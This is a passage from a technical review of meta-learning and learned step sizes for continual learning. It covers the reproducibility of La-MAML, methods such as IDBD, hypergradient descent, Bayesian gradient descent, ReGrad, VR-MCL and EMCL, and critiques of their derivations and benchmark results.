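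That explanation is weak, because a network can be piecewise linear in its inputs while its loss is curved in its weights. For a single active ReLU unit with output wx and squared loss ½(wx − y)², the second derivative of the loss with respect to w is x², which is 9 when x = 3.

For a full network, the Hessian splits into two parts:

H = JᵀSJ + (second derivatives of the outputs, weighted by the output errors)

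J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and S is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. JᵀSJ is the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian, and it does not vanish when the network is piecewise linear. According to *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (2024), it closely tracks the full Hessian during training.

ReLU does simplify the second part. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) shows for a two-layer network that, as long as no unit switches on or off, this part is zero within each layer, though not between layers. In the paper's experiment, the largest eigenvalues of the full Hessian stayed close to those of the Gauss–Newton part for most of training. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) also reports that the second part does not produce large eigenvalues. ReLU therefore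 removes much of the second part, which was already small, but leaves the larger Gauss–Newton part.

The small gap has better explanations. In the worked example, both losses have a curvature of 1 in every direction, so the exact meta-gradient is 0.9 times the first-order one. Learned rates or tuning can make up for this difference in length. Gupta and colleagues also limited the length of every gradient to 2.0, which would remove such a difference whenever both versions exceeded the limit. A gap of 1 to 2% is also about as large as the variation between seeds, so three seeds are too few to measure it precisely.

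Even if the ReLU argument is wrong, first-order meta-gradients are the practical choice on these benchmarks, because exact ones take much more computation and changed accuracy by only a point or two. The results could differ for a ReLU network with sharper curvature or a longer inner loop, and the ReLU argument gives no reason to expect the first-order approximation to be safe there.

### The reproduction

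Joseph and Gu confirmed the main results. In the single pass over CIFAR-100, they measured 60.5% for La-MAML and 45.5% for replay. La-MAML led replay by 11 to 17 points across the four photographic comparisons, close to the original range. They used the original code and mostly the original settings, so their study is good evidence that the numbers are reproducible, but it is not an independent test of the method.

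Sync was the main exception. It reached only 59.0% on MNIST Permutations with the published settings, compared with 70.5% in the original. It reached 67.9% after retuning, with large differences between seeds. Part of La-MAML's original advantage over Sync may therefore depend on how well each was tuned. Joseph and Gu found that accuracy often varied by 5 to 7% between seeds of the same experiment. They could not reproduce the cosine similarities in time because the code for them was not public.

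Joseph and Gu only partly upheld the claim that La-MAML needs little tuning. Gupta and colleagues had reported that changing η from 0.003 to 0.3 altered accuracy by only 6% with ten passes over CIFAR-100, but Joseph and Gu read the difference from the original graph as about 11%. In their own single-pass runs, accuracy ranged from 51.6% to 62.0% as η varied. Even the lowest figure was six points above replay, so a poor choice of η reduced La-MAML's advantage but did not eliminate it. The best value of η was the highest they tested, so a higher one might do better.

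### Easier tests than they look

In both photographic benchmarks, the network is given the task identity and has separate outputs for each task, so training on a new task cannot overwrite the output weights of an old one. The NeurIPS reviewer who asked for more timings also noted that recent work considered this setting trivial, and requested class-incremental results. The reviewer found the network unusual too, with few convolutional layers and very large fully connected ones, which makes the scores hard to compare with those in other papers.

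La-MAML's advantage is less reliable without task labels. Von Oswald and colleagues compared it with replay and MER in a single pass over CIFAR-10, split into five tasks. With a buffer of 200 examples, La-MAML reached 22.1% accuracy, above replay's 19.8% but below MER's 25.1%. It outperformed both with a buffer of 1,000.

Retained accuracy may also overstate how much a network has forgotten. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues, 2026) briefly trains networks on a handful of examples from an old task before testing them on it. With this step, plain sequential training, which had seemed to forget almost everything, came close to the replay methods, including on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks. The paper does not test La-MAML, but La-MAML's buffer already holds about ten examples of each CIFAR-100 task. Where the task is known at test time,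 an alternative that needs less compute might be to train without the outer loop and use those examples to refresh the network when an old task returns.

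## Other ways of learning step sizes, from 1992 to 2026

La-MAML tunes its learning rates on old and new examples together, but most other methods for learning step sizes don't use old examples. They set the rates from successive gradients on the current stream, from held-out examples of the current task, or from an estimate of each weight's uncertainty. Whether they protect old knowledge depends mostly on which of these signals they use.

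### IDBD: corrections that agree

Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, introduced incremental delta-bar-delta (IDBD) for linear models whose target keeps drifting. The model predicts w · x from an input vector x, and δ is the correct answer minus the prediction. Each weight has its own learning rate αᵢ = exp(βᵢ) and a memory trace hᵢ, which starts at zero. For every example, IDBD makes three updates in this order, using the new rate in the second and third:

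βᵢ ← βᵢ + η δxᵢhᵢ

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢδxᵢ

hᵢ ← hᵢ × max(0, 1 − αᵢxᵢ²) + αᵢδxᵢ

The term αᵢδxᵢ is the correction to the weight, so the trace is a decaying sum of recent corrections. The rate rises when the next correction has the same sign as the trace, because the earlier steps were probably too small. It falls when the signs differ, because the weight has overshot or is responding to noise.

For example, suppose a single weight starts at 0, with an input that is always 1, a target of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and η = 0.5. The first step moves the weight to 0.1 and sets the trace to 0.1. On the second step the error is 0.9, which has the same sign as the trace, so the rate rises to 0.105 and the trace grows to 0.184. On the third step, the rate rises to 0.113 if the target is still 1, but drops to 0.094 if the target has changed to −1.

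The trace approximates the derivative of the weight with respect to its own log rate. Multiplying it by −δxᵢ gives the approximate derivative of the loss (half the squared error) with respect to that log rate. The fading factor 1 − αᵢxᵢ² is a one-weight version of the factor I − αH from the backward pass through an inner loop, since xᵢ² is the curvature along that weight. IDBD carries the derivative forward in time, so it stores no past steps. Each rate eventually affects every weight, so exact derivatives would take far too much computation. IDBD therefore tracks only the effect of each rate on its own weight.

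*Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) compared IDBD with RMSProp and Adam, two standard optimisers that divide each gradient by a running average of its recent size. In the paper's main test, the target depends on 20 inputs. Fifteen of the correct weights are always zero, and the other five are +1 or −1, one of which changes sign every 20 examples. A good learner should barely change the first fifteen weights and adjust the other five quickly. IDBD learned to do this and performed as well as a learner that had been given the fifteen constant weights in advance. Adam and RMSProp did slightly worse than plain gradient descent with one fixed rate. All the inputs vary equally and share the same error, so dividing by gradient size gives every weight the same step size.

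A second test has one weight following a target that drifts by a random amount σ per step, observed with noise of size 1. The best rate is

½(−σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²))

which is about 0.10 for σ = 0.1 and 0.62 for σ = 1. Faster drift needs a higher rate, but it also produces larger errors, and RMSProp responds to larger errors by taking smaller steps. IDBD followed the best rate as σ changed.

These are linear problems with at most 20 weights, and even there the best η for IDBD depends heavily on the scale of the problem. When Degris and colleagues changed the size of the flipping weights from 0.1 to 10, the best value of η shifted by five orders of magnitude. Gradients in a deep network can vary widely between layers and tasks, so a single η may not suit all of them. Degris and colleagues say that how to learn step sizes for deep networks in continual learning is still an open problem, and suggest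 combining step-size learning with the kind of normalisation Adam uses.

*TIDBD* (2018) adapts IDBD to temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method in which an agent improves its predictions of future reward using its own later predictions. *Meta-descent for Online, Continual Prediction* (2019) introduces AdaGain, which chooses step sizes that keep the gradient small instead of directly reducing the loss. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies an agent that can store only a limited amount of information, and models this limit as noise in the agent's memory. Standard IDBD treats the noise as fixed and settles on the wrong step size, while a version that accounts for the limit finds the best one.

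### Stochastic meta-descent and hypergradient descent

Nicol Schraudolph extended IDBD to nonlinear networks in 1999 under the name stochastic meta-descent (SMD). With g for the gradient and v for the trace, the trace update is

v ← λv − α ⊙ (g + λHv)

where λ, just below 1, sets how slowly the trace fades. A rate rises when −g agrees with v. The full Hessian replaces the xᵢ² of the linear case, but the method needs only one Hessian-vector product per step, so the cost stays proportional to the number of weights.

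Schraudolph and Giannakopoulos, in *Online Independent Component Analysis With Local Learning Rate Adaptation*, used SMD to separate ten mixed signals whose shares of the mixture kept changing, each at a different speed. SMD tracked all ten without being given the speeds. This was closer to a demonstration than a test, since they discarded runs that failed to separate the signals cleanly and showed no comparison with fixed learning rates.

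Hypergradient descent uses a simpler signal. Baydin, Martínez Rubio and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, update one rate for the whole network by

α ← α + η(gₜ · gₜ₋₁)

where gₜ and gₜ₋₁ are the gradients at the current and previous steps. The update takes one dot product and one stored gradient. Starting from rates between 0.000001 and 0.1 on MNIST, it always brought the training loss closer to what a well-tuned rate would have achieved. *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2025) later supplied the first rigorous convergence theory for the method.

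Baydin and colleagues acknowledge that Almeida and colleagues had published the same rule in 1998. Schraudolph and Giannakopoulos had already criticised rules of this type for considering only a rate's effect on the next update, although the rate also affects later updates. They found that replacing the previous gradient with an average of past gradients improved Almeida's method.

For forgetting, the larger problem is that both gradients come from the current data. When a new task begins, its successive gradients tend to agree for many steps, so the rates rise just when the old tasks are most at risk. In the two-weight example from the La-MAML section, the tasks agree on a and conflict on b. The new task's gradient is (−1, 2) at the start and (−0.9, 1.8) after one step. With a separate rate for each weight and the same settings as before, hypergradient descent would raise the rates from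 0.1 to 0.145 for a and 0.28 for b. La-MAML raised the rate for a to 0.19 and cut the rate for b to 0.06. Hypergradient descent gives b the larger increase, despite the conflict, because the new task needs to move b further than a.

IDBD and SMD can both protect a weight from noise if its correct value stays the same, but not from a new task that keeps pushing it in one direction. Letting the weight change is appropriate for tracking, where the old value is out of date, but in continual learning the old task may come back.

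Baydin and colleagues mention a variant they did not test, which uses the gradient of a validation loss to update the learning rate. It would be close to La-MAML's rule if it had one rate per weight and the validation data included a replay buffer.

### Meta-SGD and sparse-MAML: held-out examples of the same task

*Meta-SGD* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) learns a rate for every weight along with MAML's starting weights. After one inner step on a few examples of a practice task, the outer loop adjusts both to reduce the loss on other examples of that task. It updates the rates using the same product of gradients as La-MAML, except that none of the held-out examples come from old tasks. A rate therefore falls when changing its weight leads to overfitting. It can even become negative, and the weight then moves in the direction that increases the training loss.

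Li and colleagues tested Meta-SGD on sine curves, which a small network had to fit from 5, 10 or 20 points in a single step. It beat MAML in all three cases. On miniImageNet, Meta-SGD scored 50.5% with one example per class and 64.0% with five, compared with MAML's 48.1% and 63.2%.

Sparse-MAML, from *Learning where to learn*, replaces the learning rates with the on/off switches described in the La-MAML section. Each weight has a hidden score, and the inner loop updates the weight only if its score is zero or higher. The score rises when the weight's inner gradients agree with its outer gradient and falls when they conflict. A switch has no useful derivative, so the program computes the gradient as if the switch were linear. This lets the scores of frozen weights keep changing, so those weights can start learning again.

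On miniImageNet, sparse-MAML froze between 75% and 79% of the weights, mostly in the early layers. Using only first-order gradients, it scored 50.4% with one example per class, about the same as Meta-SGD, and 67.0% with five, three points higher than Meta-SGD. With longer inner loops and larger inner learning rates, it froze more weights and its accuracy rose. Freezing most of the network seems to let the rest learn faster without overfitting.

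Switches slightly outperformed La-MAML's learned rates on digits, but the few-shot results suggest that the size of the rates can matter in larger networks. With a 12-layer residual network and five examples per class, learned rates clipped at zero reached 73.0% accuracy and switches reached 70.0%. With the usual four-layer network, switches did better, at 67.0% compared with 64.8% for the clipped rates.

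### Bayesian gradient descent: steps proportional to uncertainty

*Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes* (2018) proposes Bayesian gradient descent (BGD), which keeps a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ² for each weight instead of a single value. The variance measures how uncertain the weight is. For each batch, variational Bayes looks for a new distribution that lowers the expected loss while staying close to the previous one. With independent Gaussian distributions, this leads to approximately

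μᵢ ← μᵢ − σᵢ² × (average gradient for weight i)

1/σᵢ² ← 1/σᵢ² + (curvature of the loss along weight i)

The variance acts as the learning rate. Suppose two weights each start with a variance of 0.1, and every batch has a curvature of 8 along the first and 0.5 along the second. After ten batches, the learning rates are 1/(10 + 80) ≈ 0.011 and 1/(10 + 5) ≈ 0.067. The first weight now moves less because the data have determined it more precisely.

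EWC protects the same kind of weight, but it requires a signal when each task ends. BGD updates the variances throughout training and needs neither task boundaries nor a buffer. The 2018 paper reports results competitive with other continual-learning methods, though BGD did worse when it had to choose among the classes of all tasks than when the task was given. *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes with Fixed-Point Updates* (2020) derives a more general version for Gaussian distributions that allow correlated weights, and reports better results than existing methods when task boundaries are unknown.

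BGD's main drawback is the computation needed to estimate the average gradient from several copies of the network, with weights sampled from the current distribution. Meta-BGD combines this update with a two-loop method like C-MAML, so it has the same drawback. On photographs, first-order C-MAML computes five inner gradients and one outer gradient per update. If both loops averaged over ten sampled networks, the total would rise to 60 gradients. La-MAML gets its learning rates with almost no extra computation but needs a buffer of old examples.

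### Retrievable Gradients: steps that the model discards

Su, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrievable Gradients*, use learned step sizes to add knowledge to a language model temporarily. Their method, ReGrad, has three stages:

1. The inner loop computes the gradient for predicting the text of each of three passages, adds the gradients together and takes one step. The outer loop measures how well the model then answers a question about the passages without seeing them. It trains the starting weights and step sizes by differentiating through the inner step.
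2. The program computes a gradient for every document in a collection and stores it.
3. When a user asks a question, a text search finds the three most relevant documents. The program applies their stored gradients, generates the answer and restores the original weights.

Only a small adapter changes, and each of its weight matrices has one learned step size. Adding the stored gradients gives the same result as computing one gradient on all three documents, because the gradients are all computed at the same starting weights. If a developer retrained those weights, the stored gradients would be out of date.

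Su and colleagues tested LLaMA models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on nine sets of questions about general knowledge, law and medicine. ReGrad is trained on questions of the same kinds, so it is fairest to compare it with baselines that had similar training. "Parametric RAG" in the table converts each document into a small set of adapter weights. The scores are averages that combine accuracy and a measure of word overlap.

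| Method | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no documents | 51.4 | 53.5 | 58.8 |
| Fine-tuned, documents in the prompt | 53.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| Fine-tuned Parametric RAG | 57.5 | 59.7 | 60.4 |
| ReGrad | 59.2 | 61.9 | 64.4 |
| ReGrad, documents also in the prompt | 63.4 | 66.0 | 67.3 |

Without documents in the prompt, ReGrad beat the best fine-tuned baseline by 1.7 to 3.0 points. It needed meta-training, because stored gradients from an ordinary adapter made the models perform worse than using no documents. That ablation removes both the learned starting weights and the learned step sizes, so it does not show how much the step sizes alone contribute.

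Su and colleagues also compared ReGrad with ordinary continued training as the document collection grew. With the 8-billion-parameter model, continued training scored 31.9 after 7,500 documents and 27.8 after 10,000, while ReGrad rose from 42.6 to 44.1. ReGrad improved because a larger collection was more likely to contain the relevant documents. It discards each update after the question the update was made for, so damage cannot accumulate from one document to the next.

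The method needs a lot of storage. For the smallest model, each gradient takes a few hundred kilobytes, so a million passages of up to 200 tokens would need several hundred gigabytes. With the largest model, answering a question takes about 31 milliseconds, compared with 28 for the model alone and 35 with documents in the prompt. Computing the gradients on demand avoids storing them but raises the time to 56 milliseconds.

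### Memory, and rates that stop new learning

The methods differ less in memory than in the signals they use:

| Method | When a rate rises | Extra numbers per weight |
|---|---|---|
| IDBD and SMD | A new correction agrees with the trace of earlier ones | 2 |
| Hypergradient descent, single rate | Two successive gradients agree | 1 |
| Meta-SGD and sparse-MAML | A larger step would help on held-out examples of the same task | 1 |
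| La-MAML | A larger step would help on old and new examples together | 1 |
| BGD | The loss has negative curvature along the weight | 1 |
| ReGrad | A larger step would help the model answer questions about the documents | Almost none |

For a model with 8 billion weights, storing one extra four-byte number per weight takes 32 gigabytes. Adam already stores two numbers per weight, so adding a learned rate increases the optimiser's memory by half. IDBD needs about as much memory as Adam. Anyone with enough memory to train the whole model probably has enough for this too.

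ReGrad reduces the number of step sizes by sharing each one across a whole matrix, but it then cannot treat the weights in that matrix differently. In the two-weight example, sharing a rate would add together the La-MAML signals for a and b. The rate would rise from 0.1 to 0.15 for both weights, including the one on which the tasks conflict.

A more serious risk is that rates learned on past tasks are too low for new ones. La-MAML's released program can freeze weights permanently because it clips rates at zero. IDBD's exponential form avoids this, since exp(β) is always positive, but a very low rate recovers slowly. Suppose a weight's rate has fallen to 0.0001 and its target is now one unit away, with η = 0.5 and an input of 1. IDBD needs roughly 300 steps to cover half the distance, because the trace is also tiny at first, while a weight with a fixed rate of 0.1 needs seven. In the few-shot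 tests in *Learning where to learn*, exponential rates also adapted much more slowly than clipped rates or switches. The gradient trick that lets sparse-MAML's frozen weights recover also works for clipped rates, and might be the simplest fix for La-MAML.

BGD's ability to learn declines more gradually. While the curvature is positive, every batch lowers the learning rate, whether or not the task has changed, and only negative curvature raises it again.

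ReGrad's transfer tests show that learned starting weights and step sizes can also be wrong for a new domain. Su and colleagues trained them on general questions and then used them for medical ones. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.5, below the 59.7 it reached with no added knowledge. Further meta-training on medical questions raised the medical score to 61.7, but the outer-loop training also caused forgetting, and the score on general questions fell from 46.1 to 43.2. Meta-training on both gave 60.7 on medical questions and 47.8 on general ones.

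## The meta-gradient as a running estimate of curvature

EWC protects old tasks by resisting movement in directions where their losses curve sharply. *Meta Continual Learning Revisited* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that methods such as La-MAML do the same implicitly. EWC estimates the curvature when a task ends and then keeps that estimate, which gets less accurate as the weights move away. The meta-gradient depends on the curvature at the current weights, estimated afresh from the buffer at every update.

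### Two propositions

Proposition 1 covers EWC and related methods. They approximate the loss on each old task i by a quadratic, ½(θ − θ̂ᵢ)ᵀHᵢ(θ − θ̂ᵢ), where θ̂ᵢ are the weights at the end of that task and Hᵢ is the Hessian there. Where the sum of these quadratics and the new loss is lowest,

Σᵢ Hᵢ(θ − θ̂ᵢ) + ∇L_new(θ) = 0

If all the θ̂ᵢ lie close together, solving for θ gives approximately

θ ← θ − η(H₁ + ··· + Hⱼ₋₁)⁻¹∇L_new(θ)

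for task j, with η = 1. If the old losses have a total curvature of 8 along one weight and 0.5 along another, a new gradient of (1, 1) becomes (0.125, 2). The sharp direction slows down and the flat one speeds up.

Proposition 2 states that an outer-loop update with one inner step has nearly the same form:

θ ← θ − α²H_M⁻¹∇L_new(θ)

Here α is the inner learning rate, and H_M is the Hessian of the loss on a batch drawn from the buffer and the current task.

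### Checking the inverse Hessian

Proposition 1 describes a single step to a compromise between tasks, and it does not work as a repeated update rule. Suppose the old loss is 2x² and the new one is ½(x − 1)². Their sum is lowest at x = 0.2. Starting from 0, the first step moves x to 0.25, which is close, but the second moves it to 0.44, and further steps approach 1, where the old task has no influence. EWC avoids this because its penalty keeps pulling the weights back. The proposition also assumes that training on each old task has converged, which is doubtful after a single pass.

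The derivation of Proposition 2 has more serious problems. Wu and colleagues assume that the inner step ends close to θ*, the best weights for all tasks so far. They expand the gradient of the joint loss around θ and set it to zero at θ*:

∇L_all(θ) + H_M(θ* − θ) + (a third-derivative term) = 0

They then drop ∇L_all(θ) as negligible. But near a minimum this term is about as large as the next one, and for a quadratic loss the two cancel exactly. Keeping it would give θ* ≈ θ − H_M⁻¹∇L_all(θ), which is Newton's method on the joint loss and is not specific to meta-learning.

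With that term gone, the new task's gradient can enter only through the third-derivative term, which is zero for a quadratic loss. This term contains α² times the square of each gradient component. Wu and colleagues replace the square with the component itself. They argue that α² makes the difference small, but it shrinks the term they keep by the same factor. The replacement also changes the sign wherever a component is negative, because its square is positive.

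A weaker version of the claim does hold. Suppose the weights are at a minimum of the old loss, so that g_old = 0. After an inner step on new data, the old gradient is about −αH_old g_new, and the first-order meta-gradient is

(I − αH_old − αH_new) g_new

The old tasks' curvature therefore slows the update. With α = 0.1, the same curvatures of 8 and 0.5 for the old tasks, and a nearly flat new loss, the factors are 0.2 and 0.95. The sharp weight moves about a fifth as far as the flat one, whereas with the inverse Hessian it would move a sixteenth as far. This curvature estimate is also up to date and includes interactions between weights that EWC's separate penalties leave out.

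Plain replay responds to the same curvature slightly later than the outer loop, which corrects for it in advance. Replay's first update from the old minimum uses only g_new because the old gradient is zero there. Once the weights have moved, the old gradient is no longer zero and pulls them back.

### Noise from the buffer, and VR-MCL

The quality of the curvature estimate depends on the replay batch. In this study, TinyImageNet is split into 20 tasks of ten classes each. Near the end of the stream, a random batch of 32 stored examples misses any given task about 19% of the time and any given class about 85% of the time. If a batch contains nothing from a task, the loss can look flat along weights that the task needs, and the update can change them too much.

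Wu and colleagues' remedy is variance-reduced meta-continual learning (VR-MCL). Let gₜ(θ) be the meta-gradient at weights θ on the data of update t. VR-MCL uses

ĝₜ = gₜ(θₜ) + r[ĝₜ₋₁ − gₜ(θₜ₋₁)]

where r is 0.25 in the experiments. The bracket compares the previous estimate with what the new batch gives at the same old weights, so it indicates how unusual the new batch is. Suppose the true meta-gradient was 1.0 at the old weights and is 0.9 now, and the previous estimate was 1.1. If the new batch reads 0.5 too high at both points, it gives 1.5 and 1.4. The corrected value is 1.4 + 0.25(1.1 − 1.5) = 1.3, and the error falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

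If errors are independent between batches and change little from one set of weights to the next, the variance settles at (1 − r)/(1 + r) times its original value, or 60% for r = 0.25. Making the batch two thirds larger would reduce the variance by the same amount.

The correction requires a second meta-gradient at every update, so the program has to run the inner loop again from the previous weights, on the same data, and differentiate through it. With k inner steps, this raises the number of inner gradients per update from k to 2k. The method also stores the previous weights and the previous estimate, which adds two numbers per weight. In a single pass over CIFAR-10, La-MAML took 751 seconds, VR-MCL 1,297 and MER 20,698.

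Wu and colleagues also prove that VR-MCL's regret, the gap between its loss and the best achievable, grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of updates. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

### Class-incremental results

The main tests use the single-pass, class-incremental setting. CIFAR-10 is split into five tasks of two classes each, and CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each. The network is a small ResNet-18 with a buffer of 1,000 examples. The table shows retained accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

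| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 17.0 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| EWC (online version) | 17.1 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Replay | 43.8 | 16.1 | 11.1 |
| MER | 36.9 | unstable | unstable |
| La-MAML | 33.4 | 11.8 | 6.7 |
| Best other method | 54.9 | 17.9 | 11.5 |
| VR-MCL | 56.5 | 19.5 | 13.3 |

The best other method on each dataset is a version of replay. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet it corrects the output layer's bias toward recent classes, and on CIFAR-100 it keeps two slowly changing copies of the network.

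La-MAML does worse than plain replay on all three benchmarks, but noisy curvature is not the main reason. Its outer loop compares each example's class only with other classes from the same task, so the network never learns to distinguish classes from different tasks, which is exactly what this test requires. VR-MCL's outer loop compares all the classes seen so far. Wu and colleagues separated the two changes on CIFAR-10:

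| | Classes of the same task only | All classes seen so far |
|---|---|---|
| Without variance reduction | 33.4 | 52.4 |
| With variance reduction | 35.7 | 56.5 |

The change in classes alone accounts for 19 points of VR-MCL's 23-point lead over La-MAML. Variance reduction adds 2.2 points with the old comparison and 4.1 with the new one. The corrected meta-learning method without variance reduction still beats replay by almost nine points, but some of that lead may also come from how it handles classes, since no run makes a similar change to replay.

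Other ways of reducing noise also work. A larger replay batch without the correction formula reached 55.0% on CIFAR-10, 19.0% on CIFAR-100 and 12.1% on TinyImageNet, so the formula adds only about 0.5 to 1.5 points. Ordinary momentum, which averages successive meta-gradients, did worse (53.2%, 16.1% and 9.8%). Training La-MAML for two passes took slightly longer than VR-MCL but reached only 38.9% on CIFAR-10.

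VR-MCL forgot almost nothing on CIFAR-100, partly because it had learned each task less well than replay had. Its backward transfer, the same measure as BTI, was −0.2, compared with −31.2 for replay. Together with the final accuracies, these figures imply that average accuracy on each task just after learning it was only about 20% for VR-MCL and about 44% for replay.

VR-MCL's lead also depends on the setting. With five passes over CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 67.3%, within 0.2 points of the two best replay methods. On a small network with three convolutional layers and a buffer of 1,000, MER reached 51.0% against VR-MCL's 52.7%. When Wu and colleagues made some classes up to twice as common as others, VR-MCL stayed ahead by 2 to 6 points, but at a ratio of five to one its lead over the best alternative was only 0.6 points.

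Yoo, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Layerwise Proximal Replay* that replay leads to unstable training even when the buffer holds every past example. They limited the network's internal responses to old data to gradual changes, which improved several replay methods regardless of buffer size.

### EMCL: importance weights instead of a Hessian

Zou and Lin (2022), in *Efficient Meta-Learning for Continual Learning with Taylor Expansion Approximation*, avoid second derivatives altogether. Their method, EMCL, estimates the importance of a weight by how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

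Ωᵢ = |θᵢ × ∂L/∂θᵢ|

which needs only the ordinary gradient. EMCL keeps a running average hᵢ of this quantity and uses it in two places. It divides the outer learning rate by hᵢ, and it adds a penalty to the inner loss that pulls each weight toward its starting value:

L(φ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ hᵢ(φᵢ − θᵢ)²

If the inner loop reaches the minimum φ of this total, the meta-gradient has the closed form λhᵢ(θᵢ − φᵢ). The lasting update therefore moves each weight part of the way toward its adapted value, much as Reptile does, but with a separate fraction for each weight.

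This formula is less informative than it looks, because at the minimum it equals the first-order approximation. The gradient of the total is zero there, so λhᵢ(θᵢ − φᵢ) equals the gradient of L at the adapted weights. In practice, the inner loop takes one step for each of the ten examples in a batch and may stop well short of the minimum.

The importance estimate has a weakness too, because a weight can look unimportant just when the network has finished learning it. Suppose the loss is 4(x − 2)² and training has reached x = 2. Setting x to zero would raise the loss by 16, but the gradient is zero, so the estimated importance is also zero. The running average delays this effect but doesn't remove it.

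Even so, EMCL matches La-MAML in the single-pass setting. The table shows retained accuracy in per cent, with backward transfer in brackets, over five seeds. Each photographic task has its own outputs.

| Method | MNIST Permutations | Many Permutations | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| La-MAML | 73.9 (−7.9) | 47.7 (−13.2) | 61.2 (−19.8) | 45.3 (−18.6) |
| EMCL | 73.6 (−10.3) | 48.1 (−14.1) | 62.0 (−16.5) | 46.5 (−17.5) |

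The accuracies differ by 1.2 points or less, about as much as they vary between seeds. EMCL also trained faster than La-MAML, EWC, GEM and A-GEM, though Zou and Lin only plot the times and don't give exact figures. They say EMCL is faster than La-MAML because it avoids second derivatives and doesn't learn its rates. But La-MAML's first-order version also avoids second derivatives, and learning its rates takes almost no extra computation.

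More surprisingly, EMCL beats EWC by 11 points on MNIST Permutations and 22 on CIFAR-100 without a replay buffer, storing only an importance and a learning rate for each weight. It is unclear how much the importance weights contribute, because no ablation removes them. On miniImageNet, replacing the inner penalty with the outer loop's learning rates lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points.

### Trust-region continual learning

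*Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (2026), from Wang and colleagues, combines replay and EWC in a single loss:

new loss + β(replay loss) + λ(EWC penalty)

The model is a diffusion model that generates its own examples of old tasks for replay. These examples are imperfect, and the errors build up as the model trains on its own output. The penalty limits the resulting drift in the weights, which defines a "trust region" around the old solutions.

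The penalty relies on a property of diffusion models that Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had described in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*. When the input is mostly noise, the gradients of different examples point in almost the same direction u. The full Fisher information matrix F is then roughly ρuuᵀ, where ρ is a single number. With this approximation, EWC takes as little compute as its usual version but captures the most important direction of curvature.

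The 2026 paper interprets the combined method as MAML with one inner step. Let δ be the distance from an old task's solution. Close to that solution, the replay gradient is approximately Fδ, and so is the gradient of the penalty, which gives

replay and EWC: (β + λ)Fδ

MAML: (F − αF²)δ = (1 − αρ)Fδ

The last step uses F² = ρF, which holds when F has rank one. As long as αρ is below 1, the two updates point in the same direction.

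But setting λ to zero leaves βFδ, so replay alone also points the same way, and so does EWC alone. With only one direction available, any update proportional to Fδ would match, so the derivation gives no reason to think that combining replay with EWC produces meta-learning. The signs also differ, since MAML's curvature term weakens the pull toward the old solution and the EWC penalty strengthens it. MAML's correction may also be tiny. On the robot tasks, ρ was between 3 and 20 and the meta-learning baselines used an inner learning rate of 0.0001, so the correction would change the gradient by at most 0.2%.

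Wang and colleagues compared the old-task part of their update with an exact MAML meta-gradient and found an average cosine similarity of 0.83. They did not compare replay alone with the meta-gradient, but the replay gradient had a similarity of 0.92 with the gradient after the inner step, so replay alone might match MAML at least as well. That figure also depends on using generated data for both gradients. With real data from the old tasks, the similarity fell to 0.28 by the last three tasks.

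### Results on images and robots

The image test splits 500 ImageNet classes into ten tasks and measures FID, the distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). The robot test has ten simulated tasks, such as hammering a nail and closing a window. FTML, or "follow the meta leader", is an online version of MAML. Forgetting is how much performance on each task has worsened, on average, since the model learned it.

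| Method | Image FID | Forgetting (FID) | Robot success (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 86.2 | 50.4 | 17.9 | 73.0 |
| EWC | 77.2 | 41.2 | 17.6 | 73.7 |
| Replay | 53.4 | 18.2 | 85.3 | 8.2 |
| FTML, first-order | 172.5 | 128.5 | 78.5 | 13.3 |
| VR-MCL, first-order | 142.2 | 96.6 | 77.9 | 11.7 |
| Trust region | 44.5 | 10.6 | 88.3 | 4.4 |

Replay accounts for most of the improvement over plain training, especially on robots. The trust region's further gain is promising but uncertain, because each lead over replay is only about one and a half times its standard error, with three seeds for images and four for robots. With the tasks in a different order, the lead grew on images (42.6 against 57.5) but shrank to one point on robots. The robot result also depends on the strength of the penalty. The success rate was 88.3% with λ = 12, but 81.0% with λ = 5 and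 84.8% with λ = 20, both slightly worse than with no penalty. The method took about 31 hours on each benchmark, compared with 22 for replay.

The comparison with meta-learning is weaker. Wang and colleagues ran FTML and VR-MCL with first-order meta-gradients to save time, so the results don't test the full methods. Both also did much worse on images than training with no protection, which is odd. Wang and colleagues suggest that errors in the generated examples affect both loops, and on a smaller set of clothing images, five inner steps gave worse results than one (48.0 against 40.8). But with such a small inner learning rate, first-order FTML should behave much like replay with half the batch size, so the large gap suggests that something else in the set-up hurt the baselines.

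### Fast recovery of old tasks

Wang and colleagues also count how many updates first-task performance needs to recover after each new task begins. On images, the trust region always brought the first task's FID back to within 30% of its original value, in 2 to 55 updates. Replay did so during the first three new tasks but not during the last six. On robots, the two methods took similar numbers of updates to regain 90% of the original success rate until the last task, when the trust region needed 2 updates and replay needed 8,000.

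The first image task is a favorable example. With the trust region, the fourth task's FID never returned to within 30% during later training, and the sixth task's never did with any method. These counts also don't measure what MAML optimises, because the model is training on the new task, usually with replay. MAML prepares a network to improve when it trains on the old task itself.

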